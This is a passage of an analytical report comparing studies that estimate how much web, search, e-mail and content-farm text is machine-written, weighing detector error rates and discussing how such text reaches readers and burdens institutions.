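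The correction depends on accurate error rates, which can vary widely between kinds of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human writing in a standard test set. When they ran it on English web pages from before 2022, when models wrote almost nothing online, it flagged 4.5%. On pages that mixed English with another language, it flagged 28.5%. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. An error in the false-positive rate matters most when the flagged share is low. If a detector with a sensitivity of 72% flags 10% of pages, the true share is 12.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 8.1% at a rate of 4.5%.

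Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the writing the model did. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram caught 72% of fully machine-written English texts in one collection and 94% of the texts in another, which people had written with newer models that typically supplied about three quarters of the words. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that it caught 59% of AI-edited texts in one test set, but only 6% to 13% of texts that a model had lightly polished. A page whose author had a chatbot tidy the sentences will therefore usually count as human.

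### Every page now online

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, saves a snapshot of part of the public web roughly once a month. It can't reach pages behind a login and misses many paywalled sites and most social media, but no other public archive is as useful for drawing a random sample.

Visokay and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, sampled 5.1 million web pages, in any language, from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They stripped out menus and footers and kept pages with at least 500 characters left, or about 80 English words. They ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on all the pages and a second detector, Binoculars, on those containing English. They then used a statistical model to estimate the true share of AI-generated text and the detectors' error rates together, with the pages from before 2022 serving to measure false positives.

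By one estimate, generative models had written or edited text on about 24% of web pages in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In 15 versions of the statistical model that allowed both the share of machine text and the detectors' accuracy to change after 2021, the August 2026 estimate stayed between 22% and 24%.

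In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They used the detector Open Pangram and counted a page as written or substantially edited by AI if it scored 0.2 or more. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. Pew did not correct this figure for detector errors, although it notes in its methodology that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed.

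Pew found a much higher share among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, about 35% compared with 10% for the whole snapshot. Older pages can account for that difference. If the detector flagged 35% of the newer pages and 1% of the older ones, newer pages would need to make up about 26% of the snapshot to give 10% overall. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and news articles and blog posts are more likely to have one than a plumber's home page. The 35% figure may therefore overstate the machine-written share of newer pages.

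### New pages and new sites

The Internet Archive, which has been saving web pages since the 1990s, records when it first saw each one. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used those records to draw monthly samples of newly archived English pages from August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one page per site. They took the longest paragraph on each page, discarded pages where it had fewer than 100 words, and ran a commercial version of Pangram on the rest. By mid-2025 it classified about 35% of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. (They also tested whether the growth of such text went with more factual errors, and found no sign that it did.)

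Graphite, a marketing firm that advises companies on search traffic, reports a higher figure in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). It sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and counted an article as AI-generated if the average result of three commercial detectors attributed most of it to AI. The AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

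Detector errors explain little of the gap between 35% and 50%. Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed fewer than 2% of articles that Graphite had generated with recent models, so correcting for these errors would lower its latest figure by less than half a percentage point. Dolezal and colleagues did not correct for such errors, but they found almost no machine-written text from before ChatGPT, so their false-positive rate was probably low too.

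A better explanation is that Dolezal and colleagues counted sites while Graphite counted articles. Suppose 90 people start websites and publish ten articles each, while ten content farms publish 90 machine-written articles each. Then only 10% of the sites are machine-written, but they publish 50% of the articles. Graphite also included only pages whose code labels them as articles, a label publishers often add to attract search traffic. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out that some paywalled sites, whose writers are presumably human, block Common Crawl. The estimate that machines write half of all new articles may therefore be too high for the web as a whole.

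He and Govindan also counted sites, but included old ones as well as new. They judged each site on 15 pages instead of one, reasoning that if the same source wrote most of a site, a detector will be right more often than wrong given enough pages. In tests, this method misclassified 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. Applied to 117,000 English sites, it classified 2.0% as mostly machine-written in late 2022 and 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. They consider these figures lower bounds because their detector, Binoculars, often misses text from the newest models. They also tried not to count sites where a model had only polished human writing.

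Newspapers have adopted AI more slowly. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with it on 88% of a test sample.

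| Study | What it sampled | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, every language, August 2026 | Pages with text a model wrote or edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues (Pew) | All English pages, July 2026 | Pages scoring at least 0.2 on Open Pangram | 10% |
| He and Govindan | All English sites, January to July 2026 | Sites that are mostly machine-written | 21% |
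| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | Sites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Articles that are mostly machine-written | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | New American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Articles wholly or partly machine-written | 9% |

Five of the six studies used some version of Pangram, and the company supported several of them with free access or research grants. There is no sign that the company influenced the results, but a blind spot in its detectors would affect nearly all of this evidence. Graphite's result depends least on Pangram, since the other two detectors it used showed a similar trend.

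### Where the machine-written pages are

Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by PageRank, which measures how often somebody who clicked on links at random would land on each site. The top group contains a few hundred sites, such as those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The bottom group makes up 90% of all sites and includes those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. In August 2026, models had written or edited text on 11.6% of pages in the top group and 27.5% of pages in the bottom group.

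The two least-linked groups of sites account for 79% of the growth in machine-written text since the end of 2021, largely because they hold about 70% of the pages. The machine-written share rose by 24 percentage points in those two groups and by 16 points on the rest of the web, so the better-connected sites are not far behind.

The share of pages containing machine-written text varies widely by type of site. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contained machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Differences in the pages' language, length and link position explain only part of the gap. Pew found lower shares in nearly the same order, from 9.4% on .com to about 1% on .edu and .gov. Its 2026 figure for .gov is based on only 669 pages, of which the detector flagged about five, so it can't show whether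 government use has risen.

Longer pages are more likely to contain machine-written text. The share was 30% for pages of at least 300 words and 15% for those under 150 words. A study that leaves out short pages will therefore tend to report a higher figure, even if its detector is perfect.

Visokay and colleagues also estimated a higher share for pages entirely in English (32.8%) than for pages with no English (17.0%). The second figure is much less certain, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine-written texts in other languages when they tested it. Under different assumptions about its accuracy, the estimate ranged from 13% to 18%, still well below the English figure.

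American newspapers show the opposite pattern. Pangram flagged 8% of their articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Russell and colleagues suspect that bilingual local papers rely more on automatic translation and other tools. To check whether translation causes false flags, they had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, which usually lowered the scores. The two patterns are compatible, since we can infer little about websites in Spain from a Spanish-language paper in Texas that translates its own English stories.

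### A tenth or a third of English pages

Pew's 10% and the 32.8% from Visokay and colleagues are both for English pages in the same archive, one month apart. At the rate of growth Visokay and colleagues found, that month accounts for less than one percentage point of the difference.

Machine-written text that the detector missed can't account for the rest. With 10% of pages flagged and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share would be 32.8% only if the detector caught about 28% of machine-written pages. The lowest detection rate that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text was 66%. At the 72% they found for fully machine-written texts, Pew's figure would rise only to 12.7%.

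Light polishing could lower Open Pangram's real sensitivity to 28%. If the detector catches 72% of fully machine-written pages and 10% of lightly polished ones, about 70% of the pages a model had touched would have to be lightly polished. But Visokay and colleagues used the same detector, so it would have missed most of those polished pages for them too. Their correction raised their estimate only a little. Their calibration figures imply that they assumed Open Pangram caught over 90% of the machine-written or machine-edited English pages in recent snapshots. It must therefore have flagged about 30% of English pages before the correction, three times the share in Pew's sample.

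Much of this difference probably comes from which pages each study counted. Only 58% of Common Crawl pages had enough text for Visokay and colleagues to include them, whereas Pew mentions no minimum length. Pew would have kept login screens, photo galleries and near-empty product pages in its sample and mostly counted them as human. If the 58% also holds for English pages and none of the short ones contain machine-written text, the 32.8% falls to 19% of all English pages.

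Visokay and colleagues made a similar comparison and concluded that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they skipped extracting the main text. Pew's 10% is below this range, not inside it as they say, which leaves a gap of roughly three to nine percentage points unexplained.

Some of the remainder may come from pages that are only partly in English. Visokay and colleagues put the share of those at 20%. If Pew counted them as English, its 10% should be compared with about 28%, not 32.8%, and allowing for short pages would lower that to 16%.

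The two teams also gave the detector different text. Pew used everything on the page, including menus, footers and legal notices. If a page contains a 400-word article written by a model and 600 words of navigation links and product names, most of its text is not machine prose, and the detector may score it below the threshold. Visokay and colleagues would have given the detector little more than the article from the same page.

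Pew's threshold of 0.2 was not especially strict. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores from the same detector as human only below 0.16. But Pew's procedure flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the one Visokay and colleagues used flagged 4.5% of English ones. Even allowing for short pages, their procedure was more likely to flag human writing, which usually means it also catches more machine-written pages. Running both thresholds on both versions of the text would show how much the threshold and the text each contribute to the difference.

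Visokay and colleagues removed the clutter and allowed for errors, so a third is probably closer to the truth than a tenth for pages with a paragraph or more of real text. Pew's figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of all crawled English pages that show clear signs of AI writing, but it is less useful for judging how much of the web's prose machines wrote.

A serious weakness of the higher estimate, 24%, is that in practice it depends almost entirely on one detector, Open Pangram. Binoculars was meant to provide a second opinion on English pages. It had caught between 34% and 73% of machine-written texts in tests, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. Newer models may be harder for Binoculars to recognise, as He and Govindan also found, or many of Open Pangram's flags may be wrong.

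Pew compared Open Pangram with Pangram's commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. This is only partly reassuring, because most pages are human-written, so two detectors can agree on nearly all pages while disagreeing about many of those flagged as AI-generated. Pew also reports a kappa of 0.61, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If the two detectors flagged similar numbers of pages, these figures imply that each flagged only about 60% to 65% of the pages the other flagged. Their totals were close because their disagreements largely cancelled out, so the totals deserve more trust than the result for any single page.

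### A plateau and an acceleration

Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has barely moved since early 2025. In *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Axios took this as a sign that the feared takeover has not happened. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages has been growing faster over the same period, and they describe the web as changing at an accelerating pace.

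The share of all pages can keep rising after the share of new pages has levelled off, because new pages gradually replace old ones. In a simple model, the yearly change is:

change in share of all pages = turnover × (share of new pages − share of all pages)

Turnover is the fraction of pages that publishers replace or rewrite each year. Suppose it is 30%, and machines write half of all new pages. If machines wrote 10% of all pages at the start, their share rises by 12 points in the first year, to 22%, and by about 8 points in the second. It keeps growing, but more slowly each year as it approaches 50%. The machine-written share of all pages can therefore keep growing after the share of new pages levels off, but that plateau doesn't by itself explain faster growth.

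Something else must have changed, and it may be turnover. The share for pages entirely in English rose by 6.7 points a year up to January 2025 and 10.8 points a year afterwards. If Graphite's figures applied to all new English pages, turnover would have had to rise from about a quarter of pages a year to about two fifths. That increase is large but not absurd, since a model can rewrite a whole website for a few dollars.

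Machine writing may also have spread from articles to other kinds of page. Graphite's sample contains no shop listings, company profiles or service pages, and Visokay and colleagues found the fastest growth on sites that few others link to, where such pages are common. Publishers that depend on search traffic had the strongest reason to adopt AI early. Their use of it may already have levelled off, which Graphite attributes to AI-generated articles doing poorly in search results, while use by small businesses such as dog walkers and roofers is still growing. This seems the most likely explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

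Either trend could also partly reflect what the detectors miss. Graphite tested its detectors on articles that three recent models wrote from short summaries, and the detectors caught nearly all of them. But publishers who give a model careful style instructions, or have someone edit its output, may evade detection more often. If these practices have become more common since 2025, the true share of new articles written by AI could still be rising even though the measured share is flat.

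The estimated acceleration depends on the assumption that Open Pangram's error rate stayed steady. Visokay and colleagues allowed its accuracy to change once, after 2021, and then held it constant. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift between snapshots. Much of the recent rise in flags was then explained by the detector becoming less reliable, and the estimated share of machine-written pages fell towards the end, to between 9% and 22%. They could not tell from the data which version was right. A large drift seems unlikely, but human writing could now look more like a chatbot's if people have picked up its habits, and pages from before 2022 can't be used to check for that.

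### The forecast of 90%

According to a much-repeated forecast, machines would produce 90% of online content by 2026. Axios attributes it to *Facing reality?*, a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency. The report was about deepfakes, so "content" presumably included images and video as well as text.

The forecast was far too high for text on the open web. An estimated 24% of all pages are machine-written, and Graphite puts the share at only half even for new articles, where machine writing is most common. If the share of all pages kept rising at the recent rate of 8.1 points a year, it would not reach 90% until late 2034. It might never reach 90%, because in the simple model above it can't exceed the share among new pages.

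To make up 90% of all pages, machine-written pages must outnumber human-written ones by nine to one, and people have been adding pages to the web since the early 1990s. Forecasters could easily go wrong by considering only the falling cost of producing text and not the amount people have already written.

These studies leave out images, video, most social media, anything behind a login, and comments and reviews too short for a detector to classify, so they don't test the forecast for the whole internet. Machines could produce a much larger share of some of those, or a smaller one. But people who cite the 90% figure as a description of the web today are wrong about the part researchers have measured.

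Predictions that machine text would soon overwhelm everything else missed by a wide margin, but even by Pew's uncorrected figure, the share of English pages with clear signs of AI writing has risen about tenfold in less than four years.

### What would settle the matter

The gap between Pew's results and those of Visokay and colleagues would be the easiest to close. Researchers could take a single random sample of English pages from one snapshot and analyse it with and without short pages, menus and footers, at both thresholds. They would not need new data, since Common Crawl's archive and Open Pangram are free to use, and Visokay and colleagues plan to release their sampled pages and scores.

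This would explain the disagreement without showing who is right. For that, researchers need recent web pages whose authorship they know. They could pick pages at random, ask the owners in confidence how they wrote them, and check the answers against saved drafts or editing histories where these exist. Some owners would refuse or lie, especially those with something to hide. The work would be slow, but about 320 machine-written pages would be enough to measure a sensitivity of around 70% to within five percentage points. If a quarter of pages are machine-written, researchers would need reliable answers about roughly 1,300 pages to find that many. The remaining pages would provide a false-positive rate for current human writing rather than writing from before 2022.

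The owners' answers should also distinguish pages that a model wrote from pages where it only corrected the grammar. Most current totals can't fully separate the pages of a small business that had a chatbot fix its spelling from those of a content farm that published 10,000 unread articles.

To find out whether growth is really accelerating, researchers would need to track the same web addresses across snapshots. They could then separately count new pages, old pages rewritten with a model, and human-written pages that have disappeared.

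## How much machine-written text reaches readers

Counts of web pages give an article the same weight whether a million people open it or nobody does, so measuring exposure requires weighting each page by its views. Suppose machines wrote 30 of every 100 pages, and each of those gets 10 views a month while each human-written page gets 1,000. Machine-written pages would then get only about 0.4% of all views. Sceptics who stress how scarce attention is expect the real web to look something like this. Only the large platforms have the records to check, so outsiders have to estimate exposure from search results, inboxes, content farms and social media.

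### Search results

AI generated 14% of the articles on the first two pages of Google results and people wrote the other 86%, according to Graphite's *AI-Generated Content Does Not Perform In Search*. The firm collected results for 31,493 search phrases in June 2025 and kept the English articles and lists. It split each article into 500-word chunks, ran the Surfer detector on them, and counted the article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI.

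The machine-written articles also tended to appear further down the results. They made up only 7% of the articles in first place, which readers are most likely to click. The share of articles that were almost certainly AI-generated also varied by subject. It was 4.5% for food, 4.7% for news and 14.1% for productivity.

In Graphite's own tests, Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones. The usual correction for these error rates lowers the 14% to about 10%, and the 7% in first place to about 3%. The 3% estimate is uncertain because most of the flags at that position could be false.

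Google may filter out much less machine-written text than Graphite's figures suggest. Graphite contrasts its 14% for Google's results with its finding that machines write about half of new articles, and concludes that AI-generated content performs badly. But Google's results include articles of every age, and machines wrote almost none of the old ones. A fairer comparison is with all English pages online at the time. Visokay and colleagues estimated how many pages had text written or edited by models in August 2026. Projecting their estimates back to June 2025 at the growth rates they found gives about 14% of pages in all languages. It gives about 20% of pages entirely in English, where the share was higher (32.8% in August 2026) and grew faster (10.8 points a year). Pew's stricter count would put the English share below 10%.

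*Pure AI Content Rarely Ranks*, a 2024 Graphite study of 2,200 search phrases, compared the highest-placed human-written page for each phrase with the highest-placed AI-generated one. The best AI-generated page was on the second page of results half the time, but so would a page placed at random among 20 results. The comparison also favored human writing, because the best of several human-written pages will usually outrank a single AI-generated page by chance. The 2025 study removed this bias by picking one page of each kind at random for each phrase, and the human-written pages still ranked higher. That could be because Google demotes machine writing, or because the sites that use it are newer and have fewer links.

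Graphite concludes that purely machine-written articles do badly but that AI drafts with heavy human editing may do well. It has an interest in this conclusion because it is a marketing firm that also builds AI tools, and it did not test the claim about edited drafts. It also did not measure how much traffic AI-generated articles get, though it suspects they get less than human-written ones.

### What Google forbids

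Google does not ban machine-written pages. In March 2024, according to Search Engine Journal, it replaced its rule against "spammy automatically generated content" with a broader one against "scaled content abuse". The new rule covers pages produced in bulk mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help readers, whether a person or a program writes them.

Sites that break the rule may rank lower or disappear from search results, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). If a Google employee imposes the penalty, the site's owner is notified and can ask for another review. Google also enforces the rule automatically, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2024), and a site that fixes the violation may recover once the software has detected some months of compliance.

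The rule is aimed at slop rather than all machine writing, so the machine-written share of results could stay the same even if Google enforced it perfectly. It is hard to tell how well the rule has worked, because Graphite's first study dates from May 2024, two months after the change, and there is no earlier baseline. That study found that 12% of results were mostly AI-generated, but it used a different detector from the 2025 study and discarded about 40% of pages that the detector was unsure about.

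### An independent check on Bing

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions taken from the titles of wikiHow articles and collected the top 20 results for each. They found enough usable text to judge 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results, and classified 13.6% of those 18,169 as mostly machine-written. For 44% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site.

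Bing ranked machine-written sites almost as high as other sites, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11, and showed them about as often. They had roughly six links each, so they account for about 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or 7.5%, even if none of the sites that He and Govindan couldn't judge were machine-written. A typical search would show one or two of them in its top 20 results. The true number is probably higher, because the detector often misses text from the newest models.

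This is a reason not to rely on search engines to keep machine-written text from readers, but it applies best to how-to questions. People accept an answer from an unfamiliar site more readily when they want to remove a stain than when they are looking for election results. Bing also handles far fewer searches than Google.

Two thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had existed before 2023. About a third of these older sites had been unused or dormant before somebody filled them with new material. For example, the former address of the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. An old address can keep its links from other sites, which help it rank. Google announced a rule against this practice, "expired domain abuse", on the same day as its rule against scaled content.

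### Spam in the inbox

Machines write about half of spam, but most people never see it. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study by the e-mail security company and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They analysed unsolicited and malicious e-mails from February 2022 to April 2025. By April 2025, models were writing 51% of the spam and 14% of the e-mails in a more targeted kind of fraud, where a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

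As in the studies of web pages, the researchers treated everything from before ChatGPT's release as human-written and used it to measure false positives. All three detection methods they tried showed a steady rise, and the 51% figure comes from the most precise one.

Despite the title of Barracuda's article, these messages were mostly in junk folders. The study used e-mails that Barracuda had already identified as unwanted, so it can show how much of the spam that filters catch is machine-written, but not whether more spam now gets past them. It also does not show that the volume of spam has grown, because the share would reach 51% if spammers sent as many messages as before and had a model rewrite about half of them.

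Attackers seem to have used AI for a good deal of rewriting. The machine-written e-mails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, and some were reworded versions of one another. Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted more clicks. But the machine-written e-mails were no more urgent than the human-written ones, and urgency is one of the main ways to make people act without thinking. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon of Columbia, one of the researchers, was not worried about AI-generated spam as long as it remained text.

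Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* covers phishing e-mails that got past filters and reached people, who then reported them. AI-generated messages had made up 1% to 4% of these reports, but their share jumped to 56% in December 2025 before falling to 40% in January 2026.

Hoxhunt, which sells protection against phishing, describes the jump from 4% to 56% as a 14-fold increase. These percentages are shares of reported messages, so they don't show whether the total number grew. Suppose recipients had previously reported 96 human-written messages and four machine-written ones. If the human-written number stayed the same, a 56% share would mean 122 machine-written messages, and the total would have more than doubled. If the total stayed at 100, attackers would only have replaced 52 human-written messages with machine-written ones. A sudden jump followed by a fall could also come from a few large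 campaigns.

Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) reports that one in three of the 3.1 billion e-mails the company analysed in January 2026 was malicious or spam. Barracuda would need a comparable figure from before ChatGPT to show that AI had increased the volume of such e-mail, and a count of the messages its filters missed to show that more of it reached readers.

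In an experiment with 7,700 people, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that messages a model had tailored to the recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. That gain is smaller than the one Heiding and colleagues found in a much smaller trial, but it is still large. It made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic messages, so better prose alone may not win spammers many more victims. But they could make the same number of messages more dangerous by using models to research recipients as well as to correct spelling.

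### Content farms and their audiences

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding another 300 to 500 each month. It counts a site if the site publishes a substantial amount of AI-generated text, doesn't clearly disclose this, and looks to an average reader like the work of human journalists. Pangram's detector finds candidate sites, and NewsGuard's analysts check them.

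Some of the growth may come from better searching, since NewsGuard announced a new detection system along with the figure. Its list is also far from complete. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that one investigator has found five times as many in French alone. The two counts may use different definitions, but both show that such sites are numerous, and neither measures how many people read them.

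Most of these sites earn money from advertisements that software places automatically, often without the advertiser knowing where. One site, News 24, falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl over the choice of a halftime performer, though Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The story carried ads from Expedia, AT&T and other large companies. NewsGuard had earlier found 141 well-known brands advertising on such sites within two months.

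AI-generated sites need few readers to pay for themselves. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network that spent less than $2.25 on each article page and covered its sites in ad banners. If each view earned one cent, a page would break even within 225 views. If a page cost a tenth of a cent to write, one view would cover the cost of ten pages.

A huge number of pages can be profitable even if hardly anyone reads a given one. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared an advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts, with a single fictitious author for each site. If every post drew five views a month at a cent each, the owner would make $14,500 a month from 1.45 million views.

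Machine-written sites also tend to be built for passing visitors rather than loyal readers. He and Govindan found links for subscriptions or donations on 3.1% of them, compared with 8.6% of other sites. One group of 32 machine-written sites carried no advertisements or affiliate links, but linked to sites that were paying a Russian network to raise their search rankings. The group's posts on jewellery and science seem to have been written mainly for search engines, so counting them as exposure would be a mistake.

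A content farm can also gain readers by buying established publications. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report for Futurism, in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, that Brown Brothers Media bought publications on subjects such as space and parenting and filled their websites with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 the company said its network had passed 50 million page views a month. If that is right, some slop reaches a large readership, but outsiders can't easily verify the number, and it may include views of older, human-written articles. The company deleted large amounts of content after Futurism began asking questions, and by the end of September it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, according to a follow-up by Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*.

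A content farm's claims can also reach many people who never visit its website. The site CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. NewsGuard reports that Russian state media repeated the claim, which then spread to large social media accounts in the United States. Most people who saw it had probably never visited CitizenWatchReport.

### Social platforms and bot traffic

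Platforms differ widely in how much machine-written text they carry. Earlier studies reviewed by He and Govindan found that it grew sharply on Medium, a blogging platform, and Quora, a question-and-answer site, but slowly on Reddit. This is probably because Reddit's forums have volunteer moderators and members who know each other's habits, whereas posts on Medium and answers on Quora can attract strangers through search engines. Another study in their review found that users of a question-and-answer site reacted to machine-written answers much as they did to human ones. A platform that promotes whatever gets the most reactions would therefore not automatically rank machine writing lower.

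These figures are shares of posts. Most posts on a large platform get little attention and a few get a great deal, so the machine-written share of views could be well above or below the share of posts.

In 2026 LinkedIn introduced a button for reporting slop. The reports could help it find posts that annoy people, but they would be a poor measure of how much of the site's writing is by machines. Users will miss a well-written AI post and may report a human one that is full of clichés. LinkedIn could estimate that better by running a detector on a random sample of the posts people had viewed.

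Figures for bot traffic often come up in this debate, but they measure who visits web pages rather than who wrote them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, published such figures in June 2026. A program that downloads a human-written encyclopedia article a thousand times adds a thousand bot visits but no machine-written text, while a person's visit to a content farm counts as human even if a machine wrote the page. Bots could therefore make most of the visits to a web written entirely by people. Bot traffic does matter for judging audiences, because a site that fails to exclude it will overstate its readership.

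### Chatbots that read the web

A page that ranks eightieth in a search has almost no readers, because few people look that far. A chatbot can look further down the results, read some of the pages it finds and cite them in its answer, so an obscure page can influence people who would never have found it.

Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, often use pages that an ordinary search would not show on its first page. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that fewer than 60% of the links in them appeared among the top 100 ordinary results for the same search. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 55,393 searches in which nearly 30% of the sites that AI Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results.

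But a page that is hard to find can still be on a popular site. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* found that 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the million most popular on the web, compared with 85% for AI Overviews and 81% to 86% for the other AI search tools it tested. One version of GPT cited fewer sites from the top million than any other tool, yet its median source was more popular than Google's.

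The machine-written share is about 16 percentage points higher on the web's least-linked sites than on its best-linked ones. Even if a search tool moved 4% of its citations from the best-linked sites to the least-linked ones, the machine-written share of what it cited would rise by only about 0.6 points.

Direct measurements also point to a modest difference. Graphite put 1,000 questions to ChatGPT and Perplexity. Of the articles each tool cited, it classified 18% as AI-generated, compared with 14% in Google's results. *Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. The tools cited a small set of sites repeatedly and many others rarely.

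The quality of those rarely cited sites matters more than their popularity. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini and AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary Google searches to use popular, government or educational sites, where machine writing is least common, but not significantly more likely to use clearly bad sites, such as those with security threats. Chatbots therefore show readers some obscure pages, but there is little sign so far that most of these pages are slop.

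Readers rarely click on the sources of an AI summary, as *User First Intelligence* notes, so they have less chance to judge those sources for themselves. When a summary repeats a claim from a content farm, people who read only the summary don't see the banners and invented author that a visitor to the site might notice. The farm's visitor statistics also don't count these readers.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, are machine-written, and archives of web pages don't include them. They were publicly available in seven countries in late 2024. A year later, after Google had begun to expand them, *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) collected data on them from 243 countries and territories. Many people may now see machine-written text more often in the search engine's own summaries than in the pages it finds. This is a different problem from slop because one company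 is responsible for the summaries and can correct them.

### The records that would settle it

Google knows which results people click and which they leave after a few seconds. Email providers know how many unwanted messages they deliver by mistake and how many of those messages recipients open. Advertising networks can count the views on each content farm they pay, and social platforms can count the views on each post. Chatbot companies know which pages their models read before answering, including pages the models don't cite.

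Google could estimate how often its users land on machine-written pages by drawing 10,000 clicks at random and running a detector on the pages people reached. It could release only the total, so nobody's browsing history would be published. If machines had written 5% of those pages, the estimate would be accurate to within about half a percentage point, apart from the detector's errors. Repeating this every few months would show whether exposure was growing as fast as the number of machine-written pages. An e-mail provider could do the same with messages that people had opened.

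Exposure to machine-written text may be concentrated, so the companies would need to report how it varies by user, language and subject, as well as the average. An average of 5% could mean that everyone gets about 5% of their reading from machines, or that one person in ten gets half of theirs from machines and the rest get none. The subject matters because a false article about a drug dose could do much more harm than one about a celebrity's house, even though each counts as one view.

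Researchers could measure some of readers' exposure to machine-written text without the companies' help by recruiting volunteers who let software record the pages they open. The volunteers might not be typical, and the recordings would not show which pages a chatbot had read before answering their questions.

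## What happens to institutions that accept text from strangers

Courts, journals and councils have to read what people send them, so someone reads almost every machine-written text they receive. The damage depends on how many texts arrive and how long they are.

A modest rise in submissions can overwhelm an institution that is already near capacity. Suppose an ombudsman's office can deal with 1,000 complaints a month and receives 950. If complaints rise by 10%, the office falls behind by 45 a month, and after a year a new complaint waits about two weeks before anyone looks at it. If they rise by 39%, the wait after a year is almost four months, including for people who wrote their own complaints.

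Rosenthal's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with requests that take little effort to send, until it can't serve anyone else. Unlike an attacker, most people who write to a court or a council want an answer, and they don't know how many others are writing.

### Fifty kinds of lost friction

Arvind Narayanan played down AI disinformation in 2023, arguing that AI mostly made it easier to produce, but has since collected evidence that this change alone can cause trouble. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, current to August 2026, lists 50 kinds of text whose numbers were once limited by the effort of writing them, including grant proposals, insurance claims, patent applications, recommendation letters and messages on dating apps.

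Narayanan grades the evidence for each kind. Three stars mean that the evidence names an institution, gives a number readers can check and comes from a source at or near first hand. A warning sign marks claims that are disputed, unverified or made by someone with an interest in them. For sales e-mails, the study of spam by Barracuda and two universities ranks highest. A blog post predicting the "practical extinction" of such e-mails by 2027 ranks near the bottom. Narayanan says the post often appears in serious writing although nobody has traced its figures to a primary source.

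The grades make the catalogue more useful than most lists of this kind, but Narayanan was looking for examples of the problem, so we can't use the catalogue to estimate how many institutions have coped well or noticed nothing. Some entries also show only that writing now takes less time. One company cut the time it took to draft a sales e-mail from 15 minutes to 45 seconds, but we can't infer from that how the e-mails affected the people who received them.

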